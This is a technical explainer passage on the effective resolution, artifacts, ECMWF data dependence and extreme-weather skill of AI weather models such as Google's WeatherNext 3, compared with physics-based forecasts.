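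| Grid spacing | Shortest fully resolved wavelength |
|---|---|
| 16 km, the main forecast in 2013 | About 120 km |
| 10 km, test version | About 75 km |
| 5 km, test version | 30–40 km |

One wavelength covers a windy band and the calmer band beside it, so a 120 km wave contains two features, each 60 km wide. Abdalla also gives a looser measure, the wavelength at which the model still has half the energy it should. For the 16 km model, that wavelength was three to five grid spacings.

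ECMWF introduced the 9 km grid in 2016, after these tests. Eight grid spacings would be 72 km, but that multiple may not carry over to the new grid. The model calculates wind and temperature partly as a sum of waves, and ECMWF added grid points without adding shorter waves (Malardel, Wedi and colleagues, 2016, *A new grid for the IFS*). The shortest wave is about 31 km long on both the 16 km and 9 km grids (the Earth's circumference divided by 1,279), but it now spans four grid points instead of two. This arrangement was still in use in April 2026, according to *Horizontal and vertical resolution, hydrostatic and non-hydrostatic dynamics* (Polichtchouk, 2026).

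The additional points make the calculation more accurate, so the model needs less artificial smoothing and can represent mountains more sharply. Malardel and colleagues conclude that its effective resolution is better than that of older grids, even some that represent shorter waves. About 70 km is therefore a cautious estimate of the 9 km model's effective resolution, and 31 km is a firm lower limit for wind and temperature.

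Physics-based models can produce unrealistic detail too. The 16 km version sometimes forecast "grid-point storms", isolated points with more than 100 mm of rain in a day. Several appeared over the Horn of Africa in a July 2015 forecast, and the new grid eliminated them.

### Why some AI forecasts are blurred

Suppose a narrow band of showers will bring 10 mm of rain to one of two neighbouring towns and none to the other, and the data don't indicate which. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and 10 mm off in both towns the other half, when its squared error is 100 in each town, so its average squared error is 50 per town. A forecast of 5 mm for both towns is never right, but its squared error is always 25 per town.

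A sharp forecast in the wrong place counts as an error twice, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to blur its forecasts. In *On the effective resolution of AI weather models*, Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025) found that an ideal single-forecast model follows the average of all possible outcomes for the lead times it trained on. They also found that blurring improves a model's squared-error score, especially at long lead times, so part of an AI model's apparent advantage may come from blurring alone.

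A model's effective resolution can be much coarser than its grid. GraphCast, Google's 2023 model, had a 25 km grid but an effective resolution of 1,250 km, according to Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. They changed only the training score, separating errors in the position of features from errors in their strength. After some further training, the effective resolution improved to 160 km on the same grid.

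Other training choices also affect blurring. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of physics-based, AI and hybrid models, examined 250 hPa winds in ten-day forecasts. The German weather service's AI model kept more energy than other AI models across a broad range of scales, while the Chinese weather service's AI model lost energy at wavelengths as long as 8,000 km. The study attributes the German model's result mainly to training without chains of forecasts, and also to a finer grid and finer training data. Training on chains can increase blurring because training then minimises error at longer lead times, when more outcomes are possible.

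### Why ensemble training keeps forecasts sharper

WeatherNext 3 also trained on chains, but with the fair CRPS, a score for pairs of ensemble members that does not reward blurring in the same way. In the example of the two towns, suppose each member independently puts the showers in one town or the other with equal probability. The score is zero unless both members pick the wrong town, which happens a quarter of the time. The score is then 10 mm in each town, so the average is 2.5 mm. Two blurred members with 5 mm in both towns always score 5 mm, which is twice as bad.

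The Functional Generative Network, the design behind WeatherNext 2, makes forecasts on a 25 km grid. Alet and colleagues compared the energy spectra of these forecasts with those of ECMWF's analysis. For temperature at 2 m and humidity at 700 hPa, the forecasts did not lose energy at small scales, even 15 days ahead.

Forecasts of geopotential at 500 hPa instead had too much energy at small scales, with a spike at the spacing of the processor mesh. The excess was tiny compared with the main signal and was not visible on maps. Temperature at 2 m also gained a little extra small-scale energy at long lead times.

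A newer paper, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), found similar excesses in other AI ensembles by tracking how the wind energy at each scale changes during a forecast. Energy at the smallest scales increased in GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS ENS, which may be a sign of unrealistic features, according to the paper. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble behaved differently.

A forecast can have extra energy and still make storms too weak. A spectrum measures how much energy a map contains at each scale, but it doesn't show whether the energy is in the right place. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested the Functional Generative Network on tropical cyclones from 2025. The network forecast storm positions better than ENS did for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared, but its strongest winds were too weak during the first part of the forecast.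 The bias of ENS stayed below 10%.

This also limits what a single figure for effective resolution can show. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) defines an AI model's effective resolution as the wavelength below which its forecasts have less than half the energy of the reference data. By that definition, a model could get a fine effective resolution by adding noise to its maps. The framework therefore also measures how closely the whole spectrum matches that of the reference data, and treats spikes at small scales as a sign of artifacts.

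These results don't establish whether WeatherNext 3's surface forecasts resolve 10 km weather. The shortest wave that a 0.25° grid can represent is about 55 km long, so spectra from WeatherNext 2's design cannot show what happens at smaller scales on a 10 km grid.

### Which fine detail can move with the weather?

The processor mesh has 40,962 points for the Earth's 510 million km², so each point covers an area equal to a square with sides of

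√(510,000,000 km² / 40,962) ≈ 112 km

The mesh is made of triangles, with neighbouring points about 120 km apart and rows of points about 104 km apart. The row spacing matches the wavelength of roughly 100 km at which Alet and colleagues found artifacts.

The rest of this argument is an inference from the network's design, and Google has not publicly tested it. In a 10 m/s wind, a shower travels 216 km during one six-hour step, or about 20 points on the 10 km grid and nearly two mesh spacings. To forecast the shower in its new position, the network must pass information about the shower's size, shape and strength through the mesh, because the mesh is the only link between grid points in the main network.

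The mesh can carry some detail finer than 112 km. The list of numbers at each mesh point could encode average conditions as well as where a front crosses the area and how sharp it is. But the list is too short to encode every shower in full.

Detail that stays in one place is much easier to preserve, because the skip connection carries each grid point's inputs past the mesh. With terrain data supplied at every step, a cold valley or a warm coast can stay sharp for 15 days. But the same connection also preserves a shower at its starting point. Since the shower will have moved six hours later, the network must remove it there and create it somewhere else.

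| Fine detail | How it reaches the forecast | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Cold valley, coastline | Local terrain data at every step | Sharp throughout |
| Fog that stays in a basin | Local inputs, through the skip connection | Sharp at first |
| Front moving across a continent | Mesh | Moves correctly, with some loss of detail |
| Individual shower moving with the wind | Mesh | Loses much of its shape |
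| Shower that forms during the forecast | Learned from the wider weather pattern | Plausible at best, position uncertain |

No model can predict the position of a new shower a few days ahead. But a physics-based model can calculate how a shower affects the air around it if the shower is large enough for the grid. Most showers are too small for ENS's 9 km grid, so ENS also uses formulas for the combined effect of small showers. In practice, WeatherNext 3 and ENS probably differ most for features between about 70 and 200 km across, such as a large cluster of thunderstorms.

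According to *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), regional AI models with time steps of an hour or more can place storms well up to 48 hours ahead but represent their fine structure poorly. Models with shorter steps represent the structure better, but their errors build up within about six hours. The study concludes that no current AI method does both well at longer lead times. WeatherNext 3 publishes hourly maps but advances in six-hour steps, so it probably also represents fine structure poorly.

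The training data also limit the effective resolution. Malardel and colleagues report that ECMWF's analysis and forecasts have the same energy spectrum on the 9 km grid. A network that copied the analysis perfectly would therefore match the effective resolution of ECMWF's physics-based model but not exceed it. Any wind energy beyond what the analysis contains would come from the network itself. This reasoning doesn't cover the satellite-based rain forecasts, because the network learned those from different data.

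Google could test most of this by publishing spectra for the 10 m wind over the ocean. Abdalla used only ocean winds, partly because some scientists argue that mountains strongly influence global spectra. A model that produces fine detail around mountains but blurs showers could still have a good global spectrum, whereas over the open ocean no terrain adds fine detail. Comparing the first day of the forecast with the tenth would also show whether the detail fades or builds up.

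### Hexagons, jumps and worldwide offsets

Rasp and colleagues describe three kinds of artifact in individual ensemble members. The most visible is a pattern of hexagons that reflects the processor mesh. It appears to some degree in most variables and is strongest in rain and in the 5 km temperature and dewpoint forecasts. In the paper's example of hourly rain, the colour scale stops at 1 mm, which makes the pattern easier to see because heavy rain would otherwise dominate the map.

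The hexagons are stronger in the PARDIG rain forecast than in the IMERG one. Google's researchers think this is because the PARDIG forecast is sharper, which makes it more accurate overall but also makes flaws in individual ensemble members easier to see. The PARDIG version may therefore suit users who want the best rain probabilities, and the IMERG version those who want the cleanest single map.

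The other two kinds come from the station head. Its forecasts jump every six hours, and an offset makes a member too warm or too cold worldwide. A member's offset changes whenever the network draws new random numbers, which explains much of the jump.

### Why the training score allows them

All three artifacts have the same basic cause. The training score compares forecast and reality separately at each place and hour, so it does not measure whether the values in one member are consistent with each other. In the two-town example, it always rains in exactly one town. A network could instead produce rain in both towns in half of its members and in neither town in the other half. Each town would still have a 50% chance of rain, so the training score would be the same.

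| What each member shows | Average score per town | Average score for the two-town total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in one town, none in the other | 2.5 mm | 0 mm |
| 10 mm in both towns or in neither | 2.5 mm | 5 mm |
| 5 mm in both towns | 5 mm | 0 mm |

Only a score for the total shows that the second kind of member is wrong. Researchers also need the other score because a blurred forecast, as in the third row, gets the total exactly right.

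A worldwide temperature offset is an extreme case of the second row. Suppose the forecast for every station is uncertain by 1 °C. The network can represent this by making one ensemble member 1 °C warmer everywhere and another 1 °C colder everywhere. This solution is easy to learn because one set of random numbers controls the whole globe. Each station gets the right spread, but real forecast errors in Oslo and Nairobi are nearly unrelated.

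The offset matters when a user adds up or averages forecasts for many places. If the forecasts for 100 towns had independent errors of 1 °C, their average would be uncertain by 0.1 °C. If every town shared the same offset, the uncertainty would be 1 °C. Real forecast errors lie between the two because nearby towns share the same weather.

Google greatly reduced the problem for rain and cloud by also scoring the global average during training, but this made the hexagons worse in the station head. The added score also covers only the global average and does not constrain how neighbouring points relate to each other. Alet and colleagues suggest that the hexagons may also arise because the noise vector is too short, which would force nearby points to vary together when they should not. A slightly longer vector might help, but it would also weaken the restriction that they think encourages realistic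 maps.

Another option is to score waves directly, which FourCastNet 3, an AI ensemble model, does in addition to scoring points. Even so, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* found an artificial peak in the model's wind energy at a wavelength of about 400 km.

### How much do the artifacts matter?

These artifacts matter little for probabilities at a single place and time, because quantiles such as the median are largely free of them outside Antarctica. Some ensemble members are too warm worldwide and others too cold, so these offsets largely disappear from the quantiles. Hexagons are still visible in the ensemble mean of rain, but less so in the median.

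However, a median map can look clean because it has lost the small features altogether. If every point in a region has a 40% chance of showers, the median is zero everywhere, even though nearly every member has rain somewhere. For showers, a map of the chance of rain is more useful.

There is also good evidence that members are realistic over larger areas. Google's researchers compared the CRPS of WeatherNext 3's PARDIG forecast with that of ENS for the average and maximum six-hour rainfall over areas of different sizes. The results did not get systematically worse as the areas grew. If the network had often produced rain in both towns or neither, the scores for averages should have been worse.

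This test is limited because its standard was IMERG, which Google also used in training, and because averages over large areas reveal little about the shape of a single storm within them. The maximums are a better check on blurring, because blurring lowers a storm's peak, but they do not show whether the peak is in the right part of the area.

The network also reproduces relations between variables well. Alet and colleagues calculated wind speed from its separate eastward and northward winds and found it 4.8% more accurate on average than GenCast's. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the network reproduced the relationship between low pressure and strong wind in tropical cyclones as it appears in ECMWF's analysis, once they had removed its general bias in each variable. It learned this relationship even though its training score treated wind and pressure separately.

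### Which uses need a realistic single member?

An event organiser who wants the chance of rain at a stadium needs only a probability for one place and hour, and doesn't have to know whether any single ensemble member is a believable weather map. Google similarly says that many users rely on averages or on the chance of exceeding a threshold.

Other users need the values in each member to fit together across places, hours or variables.

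| Use | What each member must get right | Is WeatherNext 3 suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of frost at one farm | Nothing beyond that place and hour | Yes |
| Six-hour rain over a large river basin | Total over the basin | Probably, given the pooled rain scores |
| National heating demand | Temperature in many cities at once | Yes with 10 km temperatures, doubtful with the 5 km version |
| Length of a cold spell at one site | Temperature from hour to hour | Yes with 10 km temperatures, doubtful with the 5 km version |
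| Flash flood in a small valley | Place, movement and timing of a single storm | Unproven |

The 10 km temperatures received their rating because Google's researchers report no worldwide offsets or noticeable six-hourly jumps in them. The researchers have not published a test of how realistically those temperatures vary together across a country.

Flash floods are the hardest case. A flood model takes one ensemble member's hourly rain and calculates where the water goes. Rain on one side of a ridge flows into a different river from rain on the other side, and six-hourly jumps in the forecast could create or remove a sudden peak. ENS has trouble with this too, since a narrow valley is much smaller than its effective resolution, and forecasters usually turn to regional models with grids of a few kilometres.

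Users who need consistent members can correct some of the inconsistencies with a statistical method called the Schaake shuffle. It keeps the forecast values for each place but reassigns them among the members, so that places vary together as they did on past dates. This could remove a worldwide temperature offset without changing the probabilities at any station. The method needs past records for all the places, and it cannot restore the shape of a particular storm.

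## What does WeatherNext 3 still need from physics-based models, and what can they do that it cannot?

WeatherNext 3 cannot start a forecast without data from ECMWF's physics-based model, and it learned most of its 10 km detail from that model. Some AI systems use only observations, but they are either coarser or limited to one region. Physics-based models also forecast many quantities that WeatherNext 3 does not, and regional ones simulate thunderstorms directly. Whether physics-based models are better at forecasting record-breaking weather is disputed. They beat older AI models that make a single forecast, but in a test on record heat, two of Google's AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based one.

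### What comes from ECMWF

Every WeatherNext 3 run starts from two sets of weather maps, six hours apart, which come from ECMWF's analyses or short forecasts. These maps supply the starting winds, pressures and upper-air temperatures. Satellite images add recent information about cloud and moisture, but the network cannot start from images alone.

ECMWF's model also supplied most of what the network learned to predict. Rasp and colleagues used only HRES data, from 2016 onwards, to train the network to predict the 10 km analysis-based fields. When these fields show a valley as warmer than the ridge beside it, they mostly reproduce a difference that ECMWF's 9 km model calculated. Most of the hourly training fields are short ECMWF forecasts, not analyses.

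Even the parts of WeatherNext 3 that learn from observations depend on ECMWF. Google used ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis to reject implausible station readings and to fill in some of the pseudo-stations. The separate network that produces PARDIG, Google's rainfall estimate, uses ECMWF's weather maps along with satellite data.

This dependence doesn't prevent WeatherNext 3 from beating ECMWF's own forecasts, because a network can learn to predict the next analysis better than the physics-based model does. But it leaves errors in the starting conditions, a large source of forecast error, outside Google's control. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better models could add one to two days of useful lead time, while better starting conditions could add four to five days. WeatherNext 3 gained about six hours of lead time over WeatherNext 2.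 The paper also reports that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations, though many of the unused ones probably duplicate others, so less information is lost than that figure suggests.

### When ECMWF changes its model

An upgrade at ECMWF changes the data that WeatherNext 3 starts from. After ECMWF switched to Cycle 50r1 on 12 May 2026, Google trained the production model on data up to 30 June. Including experimental data from 20 January onwards, this covered 162 days of the new version, about 4% of the period since 2016. Those days include no autumn and no peak of the Atlantic hurricane season, so the network was not trained on how the new version represents either.

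WeatherNext 2 had no such training, because its training ended before the new version existed, but Google still ran it on the new analyses in the live test of summer 2026. For temperature at weather stations, it was about as accurate as ECMWF's AIFS ENS, which had trained on some of the new data. A network can therefore handle at least one upgrade without retraining. But some of WeatherNext 3's lead over WeatherNext 2 in that test may come from its more recent training data rather than its design.

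### Can a model forecast from observations alone?

ECMWF is trying to forecast without any physics-based analysis. Its approach, AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), trains a network to predict later observations from recent ones. The network has to learn its own internal representation of the atmosphere because it uses no analysis or reanalysis.

An early version, GraphDOP, takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts the next 12. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared it with ECMWF's physics-based model for June 2022, running both at the same resolution and judging them against observations. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the two were about equally accurate in the upper air for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics-based model was better.

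GraphDOP did better near the ground. Its typical 2 m temperature error at the start of the forecast was 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the physics-based model. It remained more accurate until day 4 for temperature and through day 10 for 10 m wind. Part of this advantage probably comes from training on station readings, as with WeatherNext 3's station head. The surface comparison also reduced both models to about 30 km, which removed the benefit of ECMWF's finer grid. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, which the researchers attribute partly to a lack of observations of conditions such as snow.

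AIFS-DOP, a newer version, uses the software of ECMWF's operational AI model. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes how ECMWF used it to reconstruct the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day, on a grid of about 112 km. The reconstruction's upper-level wind errors were close to those of ERA5 at the same resolution, but it made hurricanes too weak and dry regions too humid, and it had less small-scale wind energy than ERA5. ECMWF says ERA5 and its successor, ERA6, will remain the foundation for training AI models.

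By November 2026, ECMWF was running two such models every day, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), they process the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows and can produce a forecast within minutes of the last observations arriving. In principle, they could produce a new forecast every hour or half hour. WeatherNext 3 already starts a forecast every hour, but only its satellite images are new each time. AI-DOP could also use new readings from aircraft, weather balloons and ground stations.

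AI-DOP cannot yet supply the fine starting data that WeatherNext 3 needs, because its 30 km grid has only about a ninth as many points as a 10 km grid. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) lists obstacles that are more basic, including sparse observations and the difficulty of capturing the full state of the Earth system without a physics-based model to fill the gaps.

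### Observation-only forecasts at 5 km

Microsoft's ObsCast shows that fine resolution is possible without any physics-based data, at least where observations are dense. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions, one for the contiguous United States and one for Europe. Each forecasts temperature, humidity, wind and rain over land on a 5 km grid, in hourly steps up to 18 hours ahead.

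ObsCast uses two networks, one to estimate current conditions and one to forecast. The first uses satellite images, radar and nearby station readings to estimate current conditions everywhere. It learns to do this by reconstructing station readings that are hidden from it during training. It then creates an archive of past weather maps, and the forecasting network trains on this archive instead of a reanalysis.

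At European stations left out of training, ObsCast's estimate of the current temperature had a 30% smaller error than HRES had at the start of its forecast. WeatherNext 3 starts from the same HRES data, so this difference is a rough guide to how much its starting temperatures near the ground could improve.

Zhao and colleagues tested the American forecasts on the first three days of each month in 2023. At most lead times, ObsCast was more accurate than HRES, the American GFS and the 3 km regional model HRRR. The exception was temperature at weather stations more than 14 hours ahead, which HRRR predicted slightly better. None of the physics-based forecasts was corrected for local errors, so part of ObsCast's lead again comes from training on station readings.

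ObsCast would be hard to extend to the whole globe. In 2024, the contiguous United States had about 23,000 stations measuring temperature, more than the roughly 20,000 land stations in Google's worldwide collection. ObsCast's forecasts also got worse near the Canadian border at longer lead times, because the model has no continuous information about weather entering from outside. A global model avoids that problem but has to forecast over oceans and deserts, where there are few surface readings.

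### Quantities that WeatherNext 3 does not forecast

Besides wind gusts, visibility, snow depth and lightning, ECMWF issues many other forecasts that have no equivalent in WeatherNext 3:

- cloud base, snowfall and the type of precipitation
- soil moisture, soil temperature and runoff
- ocean waves and sea ice
- measures of the energy available to thunderstorms

The usual measure of storm energy is convective available potential energy, or CAPE. It is the energy that a kilogram of air would gain by rising through colder surroundings:

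CAPE = g ∫ (T_parcel − T_air) / T_air dz

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, T_parcel is the temperature of the rising air, T_air is the temperature of its surroundings, both in kelvin, and z is height. The integral covers the heights at which the rising air is warmer than its surroundings. If the rising air is 3 °C warmer over a depth of 8 km, and the surroundings average 260 K (−13 °C), CAPE is about 900 joules per kilogram, enough for a thunderstorm.

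Users could estimate CAPE, the energy available to storms, from WeatherNext 3's temperature and humidity, but 13 pressure levels are too few to do it well. A shallow layer of warm air can stop storms from forming even when CAPE is high. WeatherNext 3 has no level between 850 hPa (about 1.5 km) and 700 hPa (about 3 km), so its output could miss such a layer. ECMWF calculates CAPE on all 137 of its model's levels and publishes the result.

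Most of these gaps come from Google's choices and the available training data, not from a limit of neural networks. According to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS*, the second version of AIFS forecasts 11 wave variables. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (Hahner and Zampieri, 2026) describes an AI model extended to waves, sea ice and the surface ocean. For nearly all the marine variables tested, it gained about a day of lead time over physics-based models. Adding a variable still requires a long record of it, and for quantities with few direct measurements, such as soil moisture, that record usually comes from a physics-based model.

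### Fields that obey the same laws

A physics-based model calculates its variables from one set of equations, which links them to each other. For example, warm air takes up more space than cold air, so the average temperature between two pressure levels determines the distance between them:

distance = (R × T / g) × ln(p₁ / p₂)

R is the gas constant for dry air, 287 joules per kilogram per kelvin, T is the average temperature in kelvin (ignoring the small effect of moisture), and p₁ and p₂ are the two pressures. For air averaging 260 K, the 1000 and 500 hPa levels are about 5,270 m apart, and each extra degree adds 20 m to that distance.

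ECMWF's model builds the relation between temperature and the heights of pressure levels into its equations. WeatherNext 3 predicts them as separate outputs, and its training score doesn't measure whether they agree. It also gives three different rain totals for the same hour. In a physics-based model, water that falls as rain leaves the air, so the rain and humidity forecasts have to be at least approximately consistent.

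Networks learn many of these relations from data. ECMWF's researchers found that AIFS-DOP had learned a realistic balance between wind and pressure, even though it was trained only on observations. Developers can also build in simple physical constraints. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* reports that such constraints substantially improved AIFS's rain forecasts. Someone checking tomorrow's temperature is unlikely to notice the remaining inconsistencies, but they can matter when another model uses the forecast as input. If wind and pressure are out of balance at the start of a physics-based regional forecast, the model produces artificial waves.

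Google suggests using WeatherNext 3's output in specialised regional models. A physics-based regional model needs wind, temperature and humidity at many heights along its edges, preferably every hour or every three hours. WeatherNext 3 provides them at 13 levels, mostly every six hours, so a storm moving at 80 km/h could travel 480 km between updates. ENS is better suited for the first 90 hours, when its upper-air output is hourly.

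### Models that simulate thunderstorms

The rising air in a thunderstorm is typically a few kilometres wide. A physics-based model with a 9 km grid must use a formula to estimate the combined effect of most storms. A model with a grid of 1 to 3 km can simulate individual storms, including the rising air, the rain and the cold air that spreads out beneath them. This lets forecasters see whether storms are likely to stay separate, form a line or begin to rotate.

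| Physics-based model | Area | Grid spacing | New forecasts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKV | UK and surroundings | 1.5 km in the finest part | 24 |
| ICON-D2 | Germany and neighbouring countries | About 2 km | 8 |
| HRRR | Contiguous United States | 3 km | 24 |
| Destination Earth | Global | 4.4 km | 1 |

Even these models represent small storms crudely. If a model needs about seven grid spacings to represent a wave fully, the shortest wavelength HRRR can fully represent is about 21 km, which is enough for a line of storms but not for the details of a single storm.

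Destination Earth, a European Union programme, includes a global version of ECMWF's physics-based model on a 4.4 km grid. This version runs only a few days ahead and produces a single forecast instead of an ensemble. Computing is usually estimated to grow with the cube of the resolution, so one forecast takes about nine times as much as one on a 9 km grid. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* reports that the 4.4 km version has higher skill scores than the operational model. Its grid is still too coarse for most individual thunderstorms, but it can represent mountains, coasts and large storm systems more accurately than a 9 km grid.

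*Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that nobody has yet built a global AI system that makes medium-range forecasts directly at kilometre scale. It describes high resolution as essential for forecasting intense rain and the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. Where the large-scale weather matters most, it recommends running a coarse global forecast and using a second network to add local detail only where users need it, which takes less computing.

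### Are physics-based models better at record-breaking weather?

AI models learn from past weather, so they might fail when the weather is more extreme than anything in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, the study that Gear Live cited. HRES beat three older AI models on record heat, cold and wind. Engelke, one of the researchers, told Carbon Brief in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range of" their training data. A press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT (2026), lists possible remedies, such as adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining AI with physics.

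In a detailed reply in October, Wessel and colleagues, who are academic researchers, argued that the comparison was unfair because the two kinds of forecast have different aims. A single-forecast AI model trained on squared error predicts the average of all possible outcomes, while HRES calculates one of them.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 39 °C. The chance of a record is 40%, but the average is 38 °C, so a perfect forecast of the average would not show a record. A physics-based forecast that follows one of the five outcomes at random would show a record 40% of the time. Google similarly warns in its guide that single-forecast models smooth out detail, and says its ensembles do so less.

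To avoid the problem, Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, testing WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, Google's earlier ensemble, against ENS on record heat over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The results below are for forecasts three days ahead. Ideally, the number of records that occurred would equal the number forecast.

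| Forecast | Reduction in Brier score for records, relative to ENS | Records that occurred per 100 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | None | 148 |
| ENS with statistical correction | 14% | 72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 94–96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 97 |

The uncorrected ENS forecast too few records. Correction greatly reduced the number it missed but added false alarms, and the corrected version forecast too many records. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were almost exactly right, but its advantage over ENS shrank at longer forecast ranges. For temperatures in the hottest 1% for a place and season, the two AI ensembles' advantage over ENS fell from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14% and 18% at five days.

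These results are strong evidence that AI models can forecast record heat, but they do not show how WeatherNext 3 compares with today's ENS, because ENS still had an 18 km grid in 2022 and ECMWF has upgraded the model several times since. A local record may also fall within the range of the training data. A temperature of 38 °C might be a record in London but not in Madrid, and a network that uses the same weights everywhere can learn from both cities. A heatwave hotter than anything in a similar climate would be a harder test.

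### How the standard changes the winner

The choice of reference data can reverse the result even for single forecasts. *Beyond the record* (2026) compared two-day forecasts from AI models with those from HRES, using only cases in which both the AI model and HRES forecast a record. This avoids the bias of selecting cases by what happened, which tends to favour whichever model predicts more extreme values. The results for GraphCast, Google's 2023 model, were typical for heat.

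| Record | Cases | Error against ERA5: GraphCast / HRES | Error against ECMWF's operational analysis: GraphCast / HRES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1,716 | 1.07 / 1.31 °C | 1.09 / 0.90 °C |
| Cold | 370 | 1.08 / 1.08 °C | 1.11 / 0.71 °C |
| Wind | 824 | 0.90 / 1.11 m/s | 1.00 / 0.98 m/s |

For heat, GraphCast beat HRES when both were scored against ERA5, the main source of GraphCast's training data, but HRES beat GraphCast when they were scored against the analysis that HRES's own model helps to produce, so neither reference is neutral. Station readings are a better standard, and Wessel and colleagues report that the AI ensembles' advantage for heat also holds against them.

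The evidence for other extremes is mixed. In earlier studies, summarised in slides that Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) presented in May, AI models predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models did, but predicted their strength less well. AI models also forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well, but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

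### Extreme rain

Extreme rain is the largest gap in the evidence for WeatherNext 3, since Google's tests stopped at 4 mm in six hours. The results for record heat are little help in judging how well it forecasts extreme rain, because a heatwave covers a large area for days, while the heaviest rain often falls from storms that last only an hour or two and are too small for a 10 km grid.

ObsCast provides some evidence that AI can forecast heavier rain. Zhao and colleagues tested it on rainfall of up to 10 mm in an hour, using the threat score, which divides the number of correct rain forecasts by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. Over the United States, ObsCast beat HRRR at every threshold for the first four to eight hours, although its scores were lower for heavier rain. Unlike WeatherNext 3, ObsCast had radar data at the start of its forecasts. The threat score also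 penalizes a misplaced storm twice, as a miss and as a false alarm, which puts a sharp 3 km forecast like HRRR's at a disadvantage.

Global physics-based models have trouble with such rain too. In the European test, ObsCast's estimates of current rainfall were compared with HRES data, which never reached 10 mm in an hour at the stations left out of training. Forecasters therefore rely mainly on radar and kilometre-scale regional models to predict flash floods in the next few hours, and many countries have neither.
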